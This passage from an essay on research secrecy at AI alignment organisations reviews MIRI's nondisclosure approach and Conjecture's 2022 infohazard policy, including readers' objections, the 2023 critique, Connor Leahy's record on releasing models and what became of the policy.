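Some of the problems that Soares had predicted soon appeared. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Buck Shlegeris invited questions from the public but warned that he could not answer many of them, because he mostly worked on undisclosed research. A reviewer who compared alignment organisations in 2019 found it hard to donate to MIRI in good faith, because a group that publishes nothing may have nothing to publish. One reader replied that few outsiders had checked MIRI's work even when it was public. Another recalled that Open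 Philanthropy, a large funder, had made a substantial donation because it liked the logical induction paper, which suggests that publishing had helped MIRI raise money. MIRI still raised about $6.4 million in 2020, most of it from Open Philanthropy, and spent slightly more than $7.4 million.

The fullest account by a former researcher covers the period before the announcement. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Jessica Taylor described working at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran workshops and had close ties to MIRI.) Taylor wrote that MIRI became very secretive as people there came to expect AGI sooner. MIRI told her and her colleagues not to ask each other about their work, in case someone had to reveal that they were on a secret project. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive who could connect people working on similar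 things.

If Taylor is right, MIRI had restricted internal sharing shortly before Soares praised its benefits. She also says the belief that AGI was near had made MIRI more secretive, which fits poorly with his argument about timelines. She was discouraged from writing a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive, on the grounds that discussing the question openly would bring AGI closer.

Readers of Taylor's account disagreed about the rule against asking. Some thought the main advantage of a group that already understood the danger was that its members could help each other, and that the rule wasted this advantage. Others answered that armies and intelligence services routinely tell people only what they need to know, because even trustworthy people sometimes let secrets slip. One critic argued that MIRI could have let researchers say they had a secret project without saying what it was,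 which Conjecture's rules later allowed.

Taylor also had a severe mental health crisis in 2017, and thought the atmosphere around MIRI had contributed to it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that the influence of a separate social circle explained the crisis better, and Taylor responded in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). Their dispute was about what caused the crisis, so it doesn't refute her description of the rule.

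In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* that the search for new foundations, which MIRI had kept closed, had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory, and he did not list secrecy as a possible cause. But slow progress was part of the reason for giving up, so any speed-up from secrecy had not been enough. Because MIRI gave no technical details, outsiders could not judge which explanation was right. The failure makes it less likely that publishing the work would have advanced capabilities, although a failed project can still contain useful ideas.

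Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, later called what seems to be the same effort absolutely the right bet, even though it had produced essentially nothing. In 2020, MIRI also kept most of its other research internal by default, but it still published some theory, including Kosoy's.

A small team that Soares later mentored had worried that his way of thinking would spread through the alignment community to OpenAI and speed up its work. In hindsight, one researcher on the team estimated a 15% chance that this way of thinking was useful enough to matter. If it was, the researcher put the chance of its spreading at 15% if the team was careful and 50% if it talked to many people, which makes the overall risk about 2% to 8%. The researcher would earlier have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which makes the risk 7% to 23%. The researcher concluded that the team should have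 shared more, but admitted that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in such cases. When estimates are this unstable, people will often fall back on their default when deciding what to share. Soares replied that he had left decisions about sharing to the team's leader.

In 2018, Soares justified MIRI's silence partly by saying that MIRI was not trying to influence anyone. MIRI reversed that position in its 2024 update, which put policy and public communication ahead of research. It had lost hope that alignment research would succeed in time; in an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers' median estimate was nine years until AGI. The public and politicians had also been more receptive to its warnings than it expected. MIRI planned to expand its research team to communicate its results better, whereas Soares had told researchers to treat exposition as a secondary priority.

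MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* set the goal of persuading the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide. In May 2026 MIRI still held that catastrophe was the most likely outcome if anyone built superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a treaty drafted by MIRI's governance team, would have governments halt dangerous advances in capabilities and restrict some kinds of AI research. The agreement would limit what researchers elsewhere could study, whereas MIRI's 2018 policy applied only to its own results.

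## What did readers object to, and what became of the policy?

Conjecture asked for feedback when it published the policy, and readers responded on LessWrong and the EA Forum, a site used by the effective altruism movement. Most were friendly. One called the policy "a fairly thoughtful document" and another called it a "great draft". Their objections were mainly about the downsides of secrecy and how the rules would work in practice. Neither discussion seems to contain a reply from the company.

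### Waiting for permission

The longest comment under Conjecture's post came from someone at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong. The commenter disliked the rule that every member of a project must agree before information moves from secret to private, and opposed decisions by consensus in any organisation that needs to move fast. They preferred that one person own each decision, perhaps with a set number of colleagues able to veto it.

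The commenter was more worried about outside reviewers. Lightcone worked on the assumption that all external parties would be too slow, and that a review expected to take days would take months. The commenter suggested that reviewers agree in advance to vote by a deadline, and that the infohazard coordinator also accept deadlines.

| Request | Proposed time to answer |
|---|---|
| Tell someone about a private project | Same day, ideally within three hours |
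| Add a collaborator to a secret project | Two days |
| Change a project's secrecy level | An opinion in five working days, then a refusal or a plan under way within two weeks of the request |
| Get outside reviewers' votes | About a month |

The commenter expected that without such deadlines, teams would put off consulting useful colleagues because the coordinator was busy, and later discover that they could have finished two months sooner. Conjecture's published rules set no deadlines. Its defence of delay covered researchers talking to strangers, not a team waiting for its own chief executive.

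By November 2022 Conjecture had moved from long projects to research sprints of about two weeks, which probably made delays from outside review a bigger problem. Even a review finished on time could take twice as long as the research. This would only affect work that had started as secret or private.

The same commenter wanted two people to know every secret, because if only Leahy knew them all, he would have nobody to think through the company's whole strategy with. By Conjecture's own arithmetic, this would add little risk to any single secret. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that nobody leaks it falls from 77% to 74% when a group of five adds a sixth person. The larger risk is that a second person could leak every secret. The chance that at least one person with full access leaks something would rise from 5% to nearly 10%.

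A second person would also have helped with discipline, because Alfour was supposed to judge Leahy if Leahy came under suspicion but, under the published rules, might not know the secret in question. The commenter did not press these points hard, and admitted not knowing what to do about secrecy in general and finding it a personal burden.

### Secrets that too many people know

Another LessWrong reader noticed that the more people at Conjecture know a secret, the harder it becomes to declassify, because each of them has a veto. If each person independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to a release, the chance that all of them agree is about 59% (0.9⁵) for five people and about 4% (0.9³⁰) for thirty. Conjecture used the same formula to show that widely shared secrets leak. The secrets most likely to have leaked already would therefore be the hardest to release officially.

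The reader wanted the number of members who had to agree to grow more slowly than the group. If four-fifths were enough, for example, the chance of agreement would be about 92% for five people and 97% for thirty. In practice colleagues persuade each other, so unanimity is probably easier to reach than the formula implies. Requiring unanimity also protects the one person who sees a danger that the others have missed. Conjecture meant to keep its secret groups small, so few projects would have run into the problem. The reader called it a minor bug, which seems right.

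### Less talk, worse research

A commenter on the EA Forum worried that reduced communication inside the company might do more harm than the leaks it prevented. The commenter assumed that Conjecture had already weighed the two harms, but Conjecture published no estimate of either one.

In its November 2022 retrospective, Conjecture judged that most of its efforts had not made meaningful progress on alignment. It blamed long projects, too much polishing and months spent making its research look good to funders, but did not list secrecy as a cause. That is slight evidence against the objection, though Conjecture had just made secrecy binding on all its staff and may not have been looking for that cause.

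The company's remedy was to publish faster, even if some of the results were "imperfect, sometimes even stupid". It said that interpretability researchers had many unshared short experiments that they ought to publish, and it urged other organisations to post often, though it exempted hazardous information. Neel Nanda agreed strongly, and thought a researcher could often find something worth a rough blog post in a single day. Within four months of announcing one of the strictest secrecy policies in the field, Conjecture was also asking the field to publish more. The two positions are compatible only if staff can quickly tell a hazardous result from a harmless one.

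### Which ideas are dangerous?

Roman Leventov complained in November 2022 that the policy was a process document, when he wanted one that would tell him whether to treat a given idea as hazardous, and why. Apart from the five examples, he could see only that Conjecture left the decision to project leads and the coordinator. He wondered whether a fuller set of criteria existed but was secret.

Conjecture had seen the gap, and in the LessWrong version it promised to revisit the rule on new projects after some months of trial and write better guidelines for assigning a status. The copy on Conjecture's own site omits that promise and contains no such guidelines. This objection has held up best, because the other rules depend on somebody first recognising a hazard.

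Other readers wanted help with conversation. One asked how to persuade a friend that AGI is near, since the natural evidence is a list of things AI can do or soon will. Another proposed that staff rehearse statements about their work that colleagues had approved after checking them for indirect leaks. People who can only answer "I can't talk about that" often give something away. Conjecture's access documents already listed what members could share, but rehearsal would have been new. The reader admitted that a file of such statements would itself be highly sensitive.

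The policy also did not address how a successful product can speed up AI progress by attracting many competitors, even if it reveals no training techniques. In its retrospective, Conjecture announced that it was building products and promised not to build models beyond the state of the art for them. Ben Pace, who had found the infohazard policy thoughtful but disagreed with some of it, replied that this might be "the beginning of the end". He thought nobody should add to the excitement about AI or prove how profitable it could be.

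### The critique of June 2023

In June 2023 two anonymous authors posted a long critique of Conjecture on the EA Forum and LessWrong. They mainly criticized the quality of its research and the conduct of its leadership, but they also brought up the infohazard policy several times.

Conjecture's leaders counted the policy among the company's main achievements of 2022. The critics thought it was a fairly standard way of dividing up research, like the silos in hedge funds and classified projects. They thought it might be worth having but was not evidence that Conjecture could do good research. They also ranked it among the most restrictive policies at any AI company and said it went further than they would advise. The policy could be both standard and unusually restrictive, because AI companies in 2022 were much more open than hedge funds.

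The critics worried that the policy concentrated power in Leahy, the only person who could see everything. Employees who did not know what their colleagues were working on, or even that some projects existed, would struggle to judge Conjecture's strategy and might not know whether the company was making AI more dangerous. The critics could not tell how serious this problem was because they did not know how much of the work was secret.

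Leahy could not declassify a secret alone, but the rules left most other decisions to him. The critics suggested changing the company's charter to give an independent board voting control once the company's valuation passed some threshold.

The critics also thought Conjecture could drop the policy whenever it liked, since either Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn it. They said the founders controlled most of the votes and venture capitalists owned about a third of the company. One investor, Nat Friedman, was a strong advocate of open source. The critics later wrote that the policy had no legal force and that people should treat it as a short-term stance, whereas Conjecture had repeatedly cited it as a reason to trust the company over others. They were only partly right about the legal force, because the non-disclosure agreements could bind the staff, although the company can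 waive them.

The critics' last complaint was about cognitive emulation, the research programme Conjecture had turned to in late 2022. It aimed to build AI systems of limited ability that reason roughly as people do, instead of reaching good answers by alien means. Conjecture withheld details of the plan under the infohazard policy. Readers had asked for a concrete research path and the assumptions behind it but, according to the critics, had got no answer. The critics recommended that Conjecture publish more unless it had a specific hazard in mind, in which case it should show the details to a few trusted researchers.

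Conjecture's rules already allowed confidential review by outsiders, because a secret project's list of members could include them. But ordinary readers would still have had to rely on someone else's judgment, as MIRI's donors had. One commenter with personal ties to Conjecture thought that only a few of its posts had met the expected standard, but could not tell whether the cause was secrecy, the troubles of a new company or the difficulty of the problem. Another asked how critics could know that Conjecture was a poor place to learn if much of its research was hidden.

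Conjecture called the document "a hit piece, whether intentional or not". It objected to inaccuracies, to criticism of strategies it had abandoned and to the treatment of Leahy, and declined to answer in detail unless the authors rewrote the document. Conjecture did not address the infohazard policy in its reply. It offered to debate anyone in public and proposed a questionnaire about plans that every AI organisation would answer.

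The company also alleged that most of the critique drew on leaks from confidential discussions with funders in August 2022. The authors answered that more than 90% came from public information and their own impressions. They softened the tone and removed some figures on planned growth and a reference to one conversation. The infohazard policy would not have covered such a leak, since it applied only to AGI capabilities.

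### Leahy's record on releasing models

The critics had a particular reason for doubting that the secrecy would last. Leahy had changed his position on releasing AI models several times.

In June 2019, as an undergraduate, Leahy announced that he had replicated GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI was then withholding. He planned to release the replica, but others talked him out of it. In July he published the training code and some smaller models. He released the full replica on 13 November, a week after OpenAI released the original. The replica was weaker than even the smallest GPT-2, and Leahy publicly acknowledged the errors in his testing.

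He co-founded EleutherAI in July 2020. In June 2021 he argued that releasing large language models would help alignment, because researchers need to study such models. EleutherAI released a model with six billion parameters that month and one with 20 billion in February 2022. It hoped to eventually match GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Conjecture published its infohazard policy five months after the release of the 20-billion-parameter model.

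The critics found Leahy's case for releasing models plausible, but it bothered them that he had gone from one extreme to the other without much new evidence or public explanation. One reader thought this criticism was cynical and unfair, arguing that organisations often reverse their policies, as OpenAI did when it moved from open to closed, and that Leahy had at least moved in the right direction.

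Leahy's explanation was that EleutherAI had never favoured releasing everything, which fits its silence about chain-of-thought prompting. He also believed that the GPT-3 paper had already done most of the damage. If so, an open copy of the same kind of model would add little to it.

Leahy's earlier work doesn't fit the policy perfectly. Code that trains networks faster is the first hazard on Conjecture's list, and the critics thought Leahy's 2019 release of training code had been hasty because it could help groups with plenty of computing power but few skilled engineers. The policy also required hiding interest in published training techniques, which is hard for an open project that releases its models and code. Leahy seems to have become much more cautious between 2021 and 2022, even if he was never as open as his critics supposed.

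### Did anyone else adopt the rules?

Conjecture admitted in the policy post that sharing secrets between organisations with similar rules would depend mostly on reputation. The company thought this was enough in such a small field, because anyone who leaked something they had agreed to keep secret would permanently damage their reputation.

By November 2022 many people and organisations had expressed support for the policy, but Conjecture reported that no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar, and that it knew of only one that had done so privately. A private commitment is of limited use because only organisations that know about it, as Conjecture did, can rely on it.

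A 2023 LessWrong thread collected what people knew about policies at other organizations. One participant quoted Anthropic as saying that it considered no research area automatically safe to publish. Anthropic decided case by case, weighing the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and had a formal infohazard review for difficult cases. Conjecture's policy left out this comparison of benefit and risk. Anthropic's included it without explaining how to make it, and didn't make secrecy the default. The participant remarked that Anthropic's procedure was less public than Conjecture's.

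The other entries in the thread were recollections. One commenter believed that Anthropic had said it would not publish capabilities research, and that OpenAI was doing much the same without a stated policy. They had also heard that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, was once developing its own policy. None of these examples involved adopting Conjecture's rules. The reasons may also have differed, since a company that sells AI has commercial reasons to keep its best techniques secret.

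Orthogonal, a small alignment group founded by Tamsin Leake, is the closest to a public follower of the policy. Its April 2023 launch announcement linked to Conjecture's policy, but a link doesn't commit the group to following it. It is unclear whether Orthogonal adopted the three levels, the access documents or the other procedures.

In a separate post, Leake went much further than Conjecture and called on people to stop publishing ideas about AI altogether. On this view, alignment researchers need to succeed before capabilities researchers do, so a result that helps both may still do harm. Capabilities researchers are more numerous and better funded. Leake also suggested that people who choose alignment may be better at working out what they need, and so may gain less from other people's ideas.

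That last step is the weakest, because Leake offered no evidence for it and researchers who work alone on a hard problem may need other people's ideas more than anyone else does. Leake conceded that alignment would be harder without open discussion, but thought the existing practice of posting interpretability results was worse.

Like Conjecture, Leake worried about drawing attention to ideas already in print, and added that labelling an idea dangerous only tells people that it is powerful. Conjecture had built a system for sharing such ideas with selected people, but Leake wrote that alignment researchers had no infrastructure for sharing ideas privately, and advised people to keep their ideas to themselves. If Leake was right, the network that Conjecture hoped to start had not formed.

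### The company afterwards

Under the original post, one reader asked for a follow-up in about six months and noted the irony that an honest one might leak sensitive information. Conjecture published a retrospective after four months, with one paragraph on the policy. In it, Conjecture said that the rules were binding on all employees and described how other organisations had responded, but did not say how many projects were secret, whether the outside reviewers had ever voted or what the quarterly reviews had changed. Conjecture does not seem to have published a fuller account since.

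No breach seems to have become public either. That is weak evidence that none occurred, because the policy let only people who already knew the secret see how a suspected leak was handled.

The two researchers who wrote together as "janus" left Conjecture in late 2022. Their essay on language models as simulators was the company's most popular post. Several interpretability researchers left later, after the company turned to cognitive emulation, including Lee Sharkey, who had led the work on sparse coding. Each departure meant that someone who might know secrets was no longer under the company's daily supervision.

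In September 2025 the policy on Conjecture's site was still dated July 2022 and still named Leahy as infohazard coordinator. He has since moved to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligent AI. ControlAI's online profile of him, *Connor Leahy*, gives his title as US Executive Director and describes him as now focused on policy. He leads the group's work in Washington, where it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and congressional staff since mid-2025.

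Leahy reportedly announced in March 2026 that Conjecture was closing. The published rules have no expiry date and do not mention closure, so if the company has dissolved, it is unclear who could now release the information its staff were keeping secret.
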